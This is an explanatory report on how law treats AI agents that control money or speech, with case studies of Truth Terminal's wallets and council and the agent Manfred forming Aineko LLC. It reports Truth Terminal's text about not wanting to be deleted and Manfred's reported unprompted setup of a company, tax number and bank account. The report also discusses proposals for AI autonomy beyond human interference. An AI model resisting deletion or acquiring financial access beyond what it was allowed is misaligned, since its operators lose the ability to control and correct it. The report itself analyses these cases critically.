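# Legal and governance structures for giving autonomous AI systems control over money and speech

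## What does it mean for an AI system to control money or speech?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying a bill or publishing a post, without a person approving each step. The system is software made up of one or more models and the tools and instructions that let it act. In recent years people have connected such software to cryptocurrency wallets, public accounts and companies, and some now want to place an AI system inside a non-profit foundation that would hold assets for it. In 2026 a draft bill in Delaware and a company-law bill in Argentina each proposed a kind of company for AI agents to run. Anyone who sets up such an arrangement has to settle who owns the money, who decides what it buys, who counts as the publisher of the posts, and who pays if the posts do damage.

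The word "agent" can be confusing here because it already has a legal meaning. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of an agent as someone with authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. An agent in this sense is a human or corporate person, whereas an AI agent is software, and calling it an agent does not determine its legal position.

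### Formal and practical control

Suppose a bot with a following on social media runs on a server that a human operator rents. The bot drafts posts, and the operator chooses which to publish. The server also holds a private key, the secret code that authorises payments from a cryptocurrency wallet, and the bot's software can use it. For anything else, such as hiring an illustrator, the bot outputs a request in plain English and the operator decides whether to carry it out. People may call these requests the bot's wishes, but whether the bot actually wants anything makes no difference under property or contract law. The example is a simplified version of Truth Terminal, the best-known real bot of this kind.

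Formal control is the legal right to decide, while practical control is the ability to make the payment or the post happen. Anyone who has the wallet's key has practical control of the wallet. A blockchain network checks that a signature matches the key, but not who or what produced it, so a payment signed by the bot's software goes through. The operator, who administers the server, can presumably read the key too. If so, both the bot and the operator can empty the wallet, but only the operator can switch off the bot.

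The bot has no formal control over the wallet or anything else. A Mondaq briefing on "agentic wallets", wallets that AI agents operate, summarizes the American position as being that AI can manage assets but cannot own them. If an admirer sends coins "to the bot", the legal recipient has to be a person, most likely the operator, though the admirer might dispute that.

An operator can also have legal title to money without being able to spend it. An operator who deletes every copy of the key except the bot's keeps whatever legal title they had but can no longer spend the money. A thief who copies the key can spend all of it without owning any. Control of the social media account also depends on the platform, which can suspend the account regardless of what the operator and the bot do.

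### From advice to action nobody can reverse

An AI system's control over money or speech is a matter of degree. The law firm Freshfields describes a spectrum from AI-assisted decision-making towards systems that decide and act under human oversight. The spectrum has to extend further for wallets, because a payment on a public blockchain ordinarily can't be reversed.

We can place a system on this scale by asking what happens if the human is asleep. If nothing happens, the system only gives advice. If the act goes through unless somebody objects in time, the system acts subject to a veto. At the far end, the act is complete before anyone could object, and nobody can reverse it.

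The example bot is at both ends of the range. Its drafts are advice because they aren't published until the operator posts them, while its payments can't be reversed once the network confirms them. Since the bot's autonomy differs between speech and money, one has to assess each power separately.

Small technical changes move the bot along the scale. If drafts publish themselves after an hour unless the operator objects, the posts become subject to a veto. If the wallet requires a second key that only the operator has, the bot's payments become proposals. The operator's habits matter too. An operator who approves two hundred drafts a day without reading them keeps the formal power to refuse but exercises little control. Even when the bot's past payments can't be reversed, shutting down the server prevents further ones.

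### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, such as a human or a company. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has a chapter on whether AI should also be a legal person. The paper describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ between categories of person and change over time (quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*, 2025).

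Legal systems grant legal personality because they find it useful, and in principle they could grant it to software. Consciousness is evidently not required. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Should AI be given legal personality?* repeats the paper's examples of a river in New Zealand and temples in India as legal persons.

Blycha and colleagues report that no AI system has legal personhood yet. According to Mondaq, no US federal statute, state law or commercial code provision recognises AI systems as independent legal actors. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version of its statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* on 7 July 2026. According to Freshfields' summary, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable.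 On whether they should have legal personality, the Law Commission said it is "not clear presently" that any AI system is advanced enough to warrant it, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

The example bot therefore cannot own the wallet it operates. A follower it cheats can sue the operator, or perhaps a developer, but not the bot, because a court cannot enter judgment against a program.

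The bot also cannot sign anything in its own right. Its software produces cryptographic signatures, which are calculations with a key, but a legal signature is an act by which a person takes on an obligation. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states to adopt, requires that "a person" execute or adopt an electronic signature with the intent to sign. Its list of persons includes individuals, corporations, trusts, partnerships, government agencies and "any other legal or commercial entity", but not software. The bot's calculation can still produce a valid signature, but that signature will belong to someone else.

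### Whose act is it?

The law attributes the actions of software to a person. For contracts in the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model act that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote it for online bookshops and automated purchasing, but its definition of an "electronic agent" is broad enough to include an AI agent. The definition covers a program or other automated means that somebody uses to initiate an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual".

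Section 14 contains the central rule that two electronic agents can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew of or reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can form one too. If the example bot buys server time through a hosting company's automated checkout, the purchase forms a contract between the operator and the hosting company.

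A contract requires intention. No human intended this one, but according to the drafters' official comment, the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment includes the acts of a person's electronic agent, "the tool", among that person's acts. The rule's stated purpose is to keep anyone from attributing the record to the machine.

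Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the resulting transaction if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also give prompt notice, return or destroy anything received, and not have benefited from it. So a follower who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from the bot may be able to cancel the order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis of AI shopping agents, seems to describe the rule more broadly, as letting users undo purchases by such agents even when the users made no error. The official comments suggest otherwise, because they class errors by the electronic agent itself as "system errors", which mostly fall under the ordinary law of mistake. An operator whose own bot orders 1,000 of something therefore has no special right to undo the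 order.

All of this rests on treating software as a tool. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explained in 1999 that the employer of a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". In the same comment, the commissioners anticipated software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and said that courts may then read the definition of an electronic agent to recognise the new capabilities. This suggests that autonomous software would also count as an electronic agent, presumably with its user still bound. The federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, gives less guidance. It validates contracts made through electronic agents where the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but does not define when that is, as the software vendor TinyFish points out in *The load-bearing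 word*.

Courts have so far attributed an algorithm's transactions to whoever deployed it. Blycha and colleagues cite *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 appeal decision from Singapore, in which the company that deployed a trading algorithm was bound by its transactions whether or not any human had foreseen them. A dissenting judge thought it a legal fiction to read a programmer's intention into an algorithm at the moment it runs. Reading in that intention is harder to justify when the instruction is as loose as "maximize yield" (one of Mondaq's examples) and the software picks the method. Still, the likely alternative is a contract that binds nobody, which commercial courts are reluctant to accept.

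Somebody will probably be held responsible for the act, but it is less clear who. The 1999 comment refers to "the person operating or programing the machine", and these may be two people. For harms, as opposed to contracts, the UK Taskforce's statement ties liability to autonomy. According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode. Moving a bot from giving advice toward taking irreversible action may therefore also change who is liable.

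Attribution also works for speech. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots.

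The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

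The case carries less weight than its fame suggests. The tribunal decided it on written submissions, an employee represented the airline, and nobody explained what kind of software the chatbot was or why the airline should not be responsible for it. "Separate legal entity" was Rivers's paraphrase of a position that Air Canada hardly argued. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary by the lawyer Sookman (2024), treats the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. The UK Taskforce took a similar view for England. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, it concluded that a business cannot avoid responsibility for false information by saying that a chatbot produced it. The Taskforce's statement is not law, though English judges have adopted earlier ones.

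### Why people want a host organisation

Rivers had an easy starting point because the chatbot was on a large company's website. The example bot has only its operator, who under the ordinary rules would personally own the coins, be the party to every contract, owe any taxes and be the defendant in any lawsuit. If the operator dies, the coins presumably go to the heirs, who may have no interest in bots.

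A host organisation is a foundation, trust or company in which someone places an AI system, and the system acts in its name. The host can own the system's wallet (in a trust, the trustee holds it), enter contracts, pay tax, answer a lawsuit and outlive its founder. Burges Salmon notes that a company has a legal personality separate from the people who run it. People use a host for this separation, because it provides a legal person whose business is to operate the AI system, even though the system itself still has no rights.

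Humans remain involved. Blycha and colleagues stress that a corporation acts through its board and that its officers can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf. Setting up a host organisation moves formal control from the operator to whoever governs the organisation, but practical control moves only if the keys and passwords move too. A founder who donates a wallet to a foundation but keeps a copy of the private key can still take the money back.

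### Why money and speech are different problems

Someone can limit the size of a payment in advance, which for ordinary spending also limits the worst possible loss. If the bot's wallet contains 500 dollars, the bot cannot pay out more than that. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that companies offering AI shopping agents already use purchase size limits, alerts and confirmation prompts. Even with a cap, a contract on credit can commit the operator to more than the wallet holds, and a small payment through a sanctioned intermediary can cause a large legal problem.

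Nobody can put a number like that on the harm a post might do, because the harm depends on what the post says, whether it is true, who reads it and what they do next. The Air Canada chatbot's answer would have cost nothing if nobody had relied on it when buying a ticket. Limiting the bot to three posts a day doesn't cap the harm, because one of the three may be libelous.

The obvious safeguard is to have a person read each draft, which puts the bot back at the advice end of the scale. An operator who checks the drafts makes a libel less likely but also makes it easier to name the operator as its publisher, a drawback that a spending cap doesn't have. Liability for defamation depends on whether a person "published" the statement. The law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the UK Taskforce's suggestion that liability could arise where a human reviewed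 the AI's output, or where a business deployed the AI to publish statements.

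## Which AI systems have been given money, a public voice or a company?

In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and researcher, created a bot called Truth Terminal and set up an X account for it. Within a few months a venture capitalist had given it $50,000 in bitcoin, strangers had launched cryptocurrencies inspired by its posts, and journalists were calling it the first AI millionaire. Ayrey has mostly described it as a bot that makes suggestions, with him and later a small council deciding what to do about them, although many reports call it autonomous.

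### How Truth Terminal posts

In March 2024 Ayrey had two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, talk to each other with no human in the conversation. He put the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms. *Truth Terminal*, a profile on the cryptocurrency site Solana Compass, reports more than 9,000 conversations, in which the two copies made up a joke religion about Goatse, an obscene picture from the early internet.

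Ayrey then tried to make a model of himself that could talk to Claude in his place. He told Pirate Wires, an online magazine, that a mistake in his code filled the training data with moments when something he said had made Claude refuse. The resulting model wrote like an attention-seeking teenager on an old web forum and produced text about not wanting to be deleted.

Truth Terminal is a version of Meta's Llama that Ayrey fine-tuned, or trained further, on his own material. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he told the researcher Zarinah Agnew that the amount was small, "maybe 500 megabytes". According to a TechCrunch profile that Solana Compass draws on, it included his journal entries, his brainstorming sessions and a paper he had written about the joke religion. What people call the bot's goals are therefore patterns that came largely from Ayrey's own writing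 and his chats with another model, which matters because he later asks the bot what to do about money.

The bot began posting in June or July 2024 (the profiles differ). Ayrey described the routine to the BBC in October 2025, and Solana Compass summarises it. The bot reads its feed and drafts replies, but it cannot post without his input. If a draft looks harmful, he asks for more options and picks the one closest to what the AI seems to want. He described the work to Agnew as selecting "branches", meaning that he chooses among the model's alternative continuations and favours the more novel ones.

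Ayrey has also said that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he does not inject messaging into its prompts. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reported this in late 2024, after a typo in one of the bot's posts had made a token's price fall. The two descriptions are compatible, since a model can write every word while a human chooses what gets posted. But that choice gives the human a lot of power, because someone who can keep asking for new drafts until one suits can get a wide range of messages out of a language model without typing any of them.

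*Truth Terminal*, the podcast notes by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), introduces an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently. That is a fair description of how the posts were worded. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* was more accurate in calling the "AI agent memecoin" label only half true because Ayrey approved the tweets.

Ayrey's approval seems to have varied in strictness. Pirate Wires reports that he doesn't let the bot tweet some things, and that he built a filter to reduce its exchanges about cryptocurrency after people had pestered it for months to promote their coins. One account threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave, and the bot responded by posting about a token, a post Ayrey must have approved if he approves every post.

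The bot's posts are advice on the scale from advice to irreversible action. Ayrey controls the account in practice, unless X suspends it, and presumably has formal control too, because the bot cannot be a party to X's terms of service.

### The bitcoin and the donated coins

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was among the account's first few dozen followers. In July 2024 the bot told him that it needed money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey, and he sent $50,000 in bitcoin as an unconditional grant. According to *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article from the Argentine outlet MDZ, when Andreessen asked where to send the money, the bot made up a bitcoin address, and anything sent there would have been lost. Ayrey created a real wallet, gave the bot's software access to it and corrected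 the post. The first expense was $1,000 paid to Ayrey for access to an image generator.

If MDZ is right, the bot never had sole practical control of the bitcoin, because Ayrey made the wallet and so presumably had its key from the start. Formal control is less clear. The bitcoin probably became Ayrey's, as the bot's operator, perhaps with some obligation to spend it on the project, though the words "no strings attached" make that obligation hard to argue for.

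Far more money came from coins that, according to Ayrey, neither he nor the bot created. The bot had been posting about the coming of a "Goatseus Maximus". On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account replied to one of its posts with a link to a new token of that name, GOAT. It was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that trades on a joke and has no business behind it. Ayrey told the BBC that he asked the model several times whether it backed the coin, got a yes each time and approved the post. Asking repeatedly was a sensible way to check that the answer was stable, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. But the repeated yes doesn't show that the bot understood how an endorsement would affect the price.

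Fans and promoters sent tokens to the bot's wallet, many of them hoping that a mention from the bot would raise the tokens' value. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain analysis firm Arkham, found 1.93 million GOAT tokens in the wallet on 15 October, worth about $635,000. Arkham also wrote that the bot created this wallet after an X user prompted it to. Ayrey said that he managed the wallet.

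GOAT's total market value later passed $1 billion. Fartcoin, which traders launched after reading one of the bot's published conversations, reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. The bot's wallets held only a fraction of these coins. The wallets' value peaked at more than $66 million in early 2025, according to data from the analytics site Dune that the BBC cited.

GOAT was trading at about 32 cents in late January, roughly its mid-October price, so it probably accounts for little of that peak unless the wallets' holdings of it had multiplied. The rest was presumably Fartcoin and many smaller coins. CryptoRank put the portfolio at $43 million in more than 500 tokens, and said that selling the donated tokens would essentially kill the projects behind them. Nobody could have spent anything close to the $66 million, which was calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by their price.

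Ayrey also had 1.25 million GOAT of his own, worth about $490,000 at the time. He said that other people had given him the coins and that he had not traded since the hype began, because his inside knowledge of the project would have made it unfair. While he personally managed the bot's wallet, little besides his word separated the bot's coins from his own, and a creditor of his could reasonably have asked for both.

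### From Ayrey's wallet to the Truth Collective

Ayrey said early on that he wanted to give up sole control. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said he would transfer the wallet to a "trust or similar" and leave its holdings alone until a transparent governance process was in place.

Ayrey also had security reasons to hurry. On 29 October 2024 attackers took over his personal X account, promoted a fake token and made about $600,000. They did not get into the bot's account or wallets, but the team moved the funds afterwards. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk* reported that on 27 November Ayrey announced a last migration to a "globally distributed multisig address", a wallet that pays out only when a set number of key holders sign. TechCrunch reported in December that moving the funds required approval from Ayrey and other members of a Truth Terminal council.

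Practical control of the money had therefore passed from one man to a group, and the bot has no key. Ayrey does not appear to have said how many signatures the wallet requires, or whether the others could move the money without him.

On 23 January 2025, Ayrey announced in a post a foundation to manage Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) summarises the post and adds that the foundation had enough capital to hire a team, make grants and buy computer chips. Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution and said the eventual goal was an autonomous entity.

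The same post disclosed that two days earlier the project had sold part of its Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would disturb the market. Ayrey and a finance committee had discussed at the beginning of the month how to manage the holdings, and they accepted the buyer's offer. The project used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT.

This sale is the best evidence that people make the AI's financial decisions. MDZ is right that the AI earned $66 million and can't spend a cent, but the people around it can. They chose the buyer, the terms and the reinvestment. The sale also fits badly with Ayrey's earlier promise of a transparent process. A committee existed by then, but the buyer was anonymous and the public heard about the deal only afterwards.

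CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* reports that Ayrey assembled the council of "highly ethical humans" to serve as the bot's agents, advocates and training data. If he means the last part literally, the people who sign for the bot's money also shape the bot's later statements about how the money should be used. That would make those statements a less reliable check on the council.

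Ayrey compared the arrangement to guardianship or conservatorship. However, a guardian acts for someone who has rights but cannot exercise them, and Truth Terminal has no rights. A foundation would own the assets, and its board would owe its duties to the foundation, not to the bot.

It is unclear whether the intended host organisation exists. Solana Compass says it is the Truth Collective, a non-profit set up in early 2025 to hold the wallets. But the same profile reports that in October 2025 the BBC called it a planned non-profit that would own the wallets and intellectual property until the law lets an AI own things. The project's official wiki still listed this "legal container" as in progress when Solana Compass consulted it. Pirate Wires, however, wrote in 2025 that the foundation already allowed the AI to enter into contracts with the help of human custodians.

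The January foundation may be a stopgap that the Truth Collective is meant to replace, which would fit Ayrey's talk of a short-term solution. Or he may have announced a foundation before finishing the paperwork, in which case he probably still has formal control of the money, possibly shared with the other signatories. A registration number would settle the question, but Ayrey does not appear to have published one, nor the country of registration, the names of the board or a current list of holdings. It is also unclear how much the remaining coins are worth, though Solana Compass says that their value has fallen a long way since the peak. Whoever controls the wallets, people who bought GOAT or Fartcoin have no claim on them.

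The bot writes drafts and answers when Ayrey asks it something. According to Pirate Wires, its most consistent position on its fortune is that it would give all the memecoin money to Ayrey, which it has offered repeatedly. If the humans treated its outputs as orders, they would presumably have emptied its wallets. They instead choose which outputs to follow, which is defensible given what the bot produces, but leaves it without formal or practical control of the money. Ayrey hopes that the bot will become an investor and sit on his board once it has outgrown its "teenagehood". Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist interviewed by the BBC, compared the public's interest to that of an audience that wants to suspend its disbelief.

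### Manfred and Aineko LLC

By contrast, the AI agent Manfred had a company before it had much of an audience. ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced on X on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a US company without any direct instruction. JBizNews reported that ClawBank cited a registration for Aineko LLC in Ohio and said no AI agent had done this before. A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible American company form whose owners are called members. Justice Conder built ClawBank through his own company, Fraction Software LLC, of Kent, Ohio.

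BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on a technology vendor's blog, lists the steps that Manfred supposedly took. Manfred applied for an employer identification number (EIN) by completing Form SS-4 on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website, and received the number within seconds. It opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and supplied the identification details that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. It also set up a wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies. When the post appeared on 3 May, autonomous trading was still planned for the end of the month. Claw Times, a weak source that mostly repeats the company's account, adds that no human told Manfred what to do at any step.

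Nearly all of this information comes from ClawBank or Conder. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* qualifies its account with "purportedly" and "allegedly", and Conder claimed a first only "to the company's knowledge". Outsiders can check the Ohio registration because the state's business filings are public, but they can't look up the tax number or the bank account, since the IRS keeps private companies' tax records confidential and banks do not disclose their customers. Public records can therefore establish that Aineko LLC exists, but not that software formed it, because a filing looks the same whoever fills it in. The speed isn't evidence either, since the IRS website also issues numbers immediately to human applicants.

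The forms raise the question of who signed them. Ohio law requires one or more persons to form an LLC, and the company must have a statutory agent in the state to accept legal papers for it. Applicants must name a "responsible party" on Form SS-4, and under the IRS's instructions this must be an individual unless the applicant is a government body. Manfred is not an individual and has no taxpayer number, so the application, if accurate, carries a human's name and taxpayer number. A bank that opens an account for a company will normally also want to identify a human who controls it.

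ClawBank's announcement does not identify that human. Conder is the most likely candidate, since he developed the software and his own company is in the same state, but this is a guess. "Without direct instruction" can mean at most that the software started the process and carried out the steps using a human's identity. That would be notable if true, but it is less surprising than it sounds. Somebody had connected Manfred to a product designed to give AI agents bank accounts and wallets, and an AI system that has the tools for forming a company and a human's details needs little prompting to form one.

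The LLC formally controls Aineko's money, through its members or the managers they appoint. Manfred can't be a member because it is not a legal person. The agreement that would name the members is private, and Ohio does not require the company to file it. Claw Times calls the wallet self-custodial, meaning that no exchange or bank holds the key. In practice, Manfred's software can presumably sign payments, and so can anyone who administers the server it runs on. Payments from the bank account are easier to stop, because the bank can freeze the account.

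The company's contracts follow the same pattern. If Manfred makes a deal with another AI agent through ClawBank, the parties are Aineko LLC and whichever person or company uses the other agent. Those parties owe any payment due under the contract, even though the two AI agents negotiated it.

### The Bermuda Declaration

Ayrey and Conder both work around their software's lack of legal standing. The Bermuda Declaration on Sovereign Agents, from July 2026, calls for AI agents to receive legal recognition and accept duties in return.

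The bargain has some appeal for people who deal with AI agents, because they could sue a recognised agent. But a duty to pay protects them only to the extent that a court can reach the agent's assets. Truth Terminal could not pay damages unless the council signed, so any duty placed on the bot would in practice depend on humans agreeing to pay. If an agent alone held its keys, a court could order it to pay but would have no way of collecting from the wallet. Recognition would have to come with a reserve or an insurance policy that someone else controls, which would make the agent less sovereign than the title suggests.

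The declaration is not legislation, so it gives no AI agent formal control of anything. Whoever has the keys, passwords and server keeps practical control.

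## Can a non-profit foundation or trust hold money for an AI system?

A foundation can own the wallet that an AI system uses, pay for the system's servers and publish its work. The AI system cannot own any of this or sue the board for spending the money on something else. It also cannot sit on the board, apart from one untested possibility in Delaware. How much the system can decide depends on where the founder sets up the foundation and on the terms of the foundation's charter.

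### Why founders choose foundations

A foundation has no owners who can vote to sell its assets and keep the proceeds, as a company's owners usually can. A founder gives it property for a stated purpose, the board may use the property only for that purpose, and the foundation can continue long after the founder's death. This structure appeals to people who want an AI system's money to stay with the AI system. The planned Truth Collective, for example, would keep Truth Terminal's coins from Ayrey's heirs and make the coins much harder for his creditors to reach.

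The idea is older than Truth Terminal. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues imagined a variant of the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. In their example, a founder who doesn't trust future employees writes archiving software, gives it money and leaves it to preserve data forever. They called this a "perpetual autonomous foundation" and took no position on whether it would be good.

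A foundation can last a century, but the language model it runs may be obsolete in a few years. If the charter limits the foundation to running one named model, that purpose may soon become impossible. Under the Cayman Islands' *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)*, a court can rewrite objects that have become impossible, unlawful or obsolete, in line with the foundation's general intent. A founder would do better to describe the project broadly and let the board choose the next model.

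At least four legal forms could serve as the host organisation:

- In the United States, a charity that one founder pays for is usually a private foundation. The IRS defines this as an organisation that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) and outside the public-charity categories. It is a tax status, and the organisation that has it can be a corporation or a trust.
- A Swiss foundation is a fund that a founder dedicates to a purpose. By definition it has no members.
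- The Cayman Islands introduced the foundation company in October 2017. Mourant's *Cayman Islands*, a law firm's guide, describes it as a non-profit company that need not have members.
- Wyoming created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) in 2024. It suits decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run partly as programs on a blockchain.

| Form | People it needs | Must the purpose benefit someone? | Main enforcer |
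|---|---|---|---|
| US private foundation (as a Delaware corporation) | At least one human director, unless the charter provides for other management | Yes, the public | State attorney general, plus the IRS through taxes |
| Swiss foundation | At least three human board members | Probably, but the general public is enough | Government supervisor |
| Cayman foundation company | Directors, a licensed secretary, and a member or supervisor | No | People named in the constitution |
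| Wyoming DUNA | At least 100 members | It must be a common nonprofit purpose | The members |

### Who can sit on the board

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires each director of a corporation to be "a natural person", meaning a human. Bayern and colleagues report that only humans can direct a German limited liability company, and that a British company needs at least one human director. In Switzerland, only humans can join a foundation's board, though some scholars dispute the rule.

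Delaware's rule has a gap for non-profits. Nonstock corporations, which have no shareholders, are the usual form for a Delaware charity, and section 141(j) lets their charters provide for management "in a manner different from that provided in this section". Read literally, this would let a founder do without human directors, and some founders might try to name an AI system as the manager.

Nobody appears to have tested that reading in court, and it would probably fail. A judge would look for someone who owes the charity duties of loyalty and care, and software can't owe duties. Section 142 also requires the corporation to have officers who can sign its documents. Section 141(j) could more plausibly support a charter that keeps human directors and requires them to handle the AI's proposals in a particular way.

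A trust has no board, so the director rule doesn't apply, and a bank can be the trustee. But software can't be the trustee, because the trustee legally owns the trust property and so has to be a legal person. The Cayman Islands generally allow companies to be directors, but that doesn't allow software to be one either.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) lets a DUNA operate without a board or an administrator. Its members must be "persons", a term that covers individuals, corporations, trusts and other legal entities but not software. A company that hosts an AI system could be a member. The definition doesn't obviously stop a founder from forming 99 more companies to reach the minimum of 100 members, though a court might disregard such an arrangement.

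### What the board can delegate to software

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, a corporation's affairs must be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, so the board can let software pay server bills or choose which illustrator to hire. The board must still set the software's limits, find out what it has done and be able to withdraw its permission. Since the *Caremark* decision in 1996, Delaware courts have also expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports problems to them. For an AI agent with a wallet, that would presumably include payment logs that a human reads.

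The board can't make the AI a voting member of its investment committee, because a committee that exercises the board's powers must consist of directors, and directors must be human.

Directors who follow the AI's advice may also have less legal protection than they expect. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. It also protects reliance on any other "person" whom the corporation chose with reasonable care and whose expertise covers the matter. An AI system is not a person, and its recommendation seems hard to classify as a corporate record. A director who approves a $200,000 purchase because the software recommended it may therefore be more exposed to liability than one who followed a human consultant. If an officer checks the recommendation and presents it to the board as their own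 report, the protection should apply.

Swiss law has a similar problem, according to Bayern and colleagues. A foundation's board that properly delegates management to humans is liable only for how it selected, instructed and monitored them. A Swiss court might refuse this limit on liability to a board that delegated to an autonomous system, and hold its members liable for the system's decisions as if they had made them. A company's shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses, but a foundation has no shareholders, so its board members would need that promise from the founder or an insurer.

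Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which governs how charities invest. The act protects a charity that takes proper care in delegating investment decisions to an outside agent. The agent owes the charity reasonable care and is subject to the state's courts. A firm that operates AI software can meet these obligations, but the software itself cannot. A foundation that wants an AI to invest its money would therefore be safer hiring such a firm than running the AI itself, although the firm's staff would then also have practical control.

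Wyoming gives software the largest formal role. A DUNA's "governing principles" can include algorithms and smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In *The Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, Section-by-Section*, Byrne (2024) reads this as allowing an association to say that "the smart contract is the contract" and calls the language revolutionary. In principle, the members could adopt a smart contract that releases money whenever it receives a signature from the AI's key. Each payment would then follow the association's own rules without anyone having to approve it.

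The members remain in charge, however. By default, a majority of the membership interests that take part in a vote can change the governing principles. The act defines an administrator as a person who works "at the direction of the membership". The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), in effect since 1 July 2026, kept that wording and clarified that an administrator need not be a member.

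### Can the purpose be the AI itself?

A private trust normally needs beneficiaries, because somebody must be able to sue a dishonest trustee. An AI system can't be a beneficiary, because it isn't a legal person. The alternative is a purpose trust, in which the trustee holds property for a purpose instead of for named people. English courts have traditionally rejected purpose trusts unless the purpose is charitable, with a few exceptions for graves and animals. In *Re Dean* (1889), for example, a court upheld a gift of £750 a year to look after a dead man's horses and hounds, although nobody could force the trustees to spend it on them.

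American law is more permissive. The Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted in some form, allows a trust for the care of an animal that is alive during the founder's lifetime. The trust ends when the animal dies, and a person named in the trust or appointed by a court can enforce it. A trust for an AI system would have to come under a separate provision for other non-charitable purposes. Such a trust can be enforced in the same way but is limited to 21 years, though some states have relaxed the limit.

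Under both provisions, a court can remove money beyond what the trust's purpose requires. New York's pet-trust law gives courts a similar power, and in 2008 a judge cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's $12 million trust for her dog to $2 million. If a bot costs $100,000 a year to run, a $50 million trust for running it looks just as overfunded. The founder could reply that the bot also commissions art and can spend any amount on it, but then the trust's purpose is largely to pay for art.

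A court can also check on a dog more easily than on an AI system, because it can find out whether somebody is feeding the dog. If a trustee replaces a model with a cheaper one, or retrains it so that it no longer generates requests for money, it is unclear whether the trustee has maintained the AI system or ended it. The trust document would have to define which changes count as ending the system, and might also require the trustee to keep a copy of the original model.

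Under Cayman Islands statute, a foundation company's objects "may, but need not, be beneficial to other persons", so running an AI system for its own sake appears to be an acceptable object. Swiss law is less clear. Bayern and colleagues note that Swiss foundations can pursue bizarre purposes within the limits of public morals, but that a foundation that only operates an autonomous system for the system's own sake might be invalid because it has no beneficiaries. A system that provides a free public service would avoid this problem. A system that runs a business might also avoid it, because the Swiss Federal Supreme Court treats all of a business's stakeholders as the beneficiaries of a foundation set up to preserve that business.

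A founder who wants tax exemption as a charity must show a public benefit as well as a valid purpose. Section 501(c)(3) lists the accepted purposes, which include science, education and the prevention of cruelty to animals. Although the last of these protects non-humans, English courts have traditionally justified animal charities by their effect on human morals. In *Re Grove-Grady* (1929), the Court of Appeal held that a reserve where wild animals would be safe from human interference was not charitable, because the public gained nothing from it. A modern court might value conservation more, but a fund for "the autonomy of an AI" is open to the same objection, since its stated aim is also to prevent human interference.

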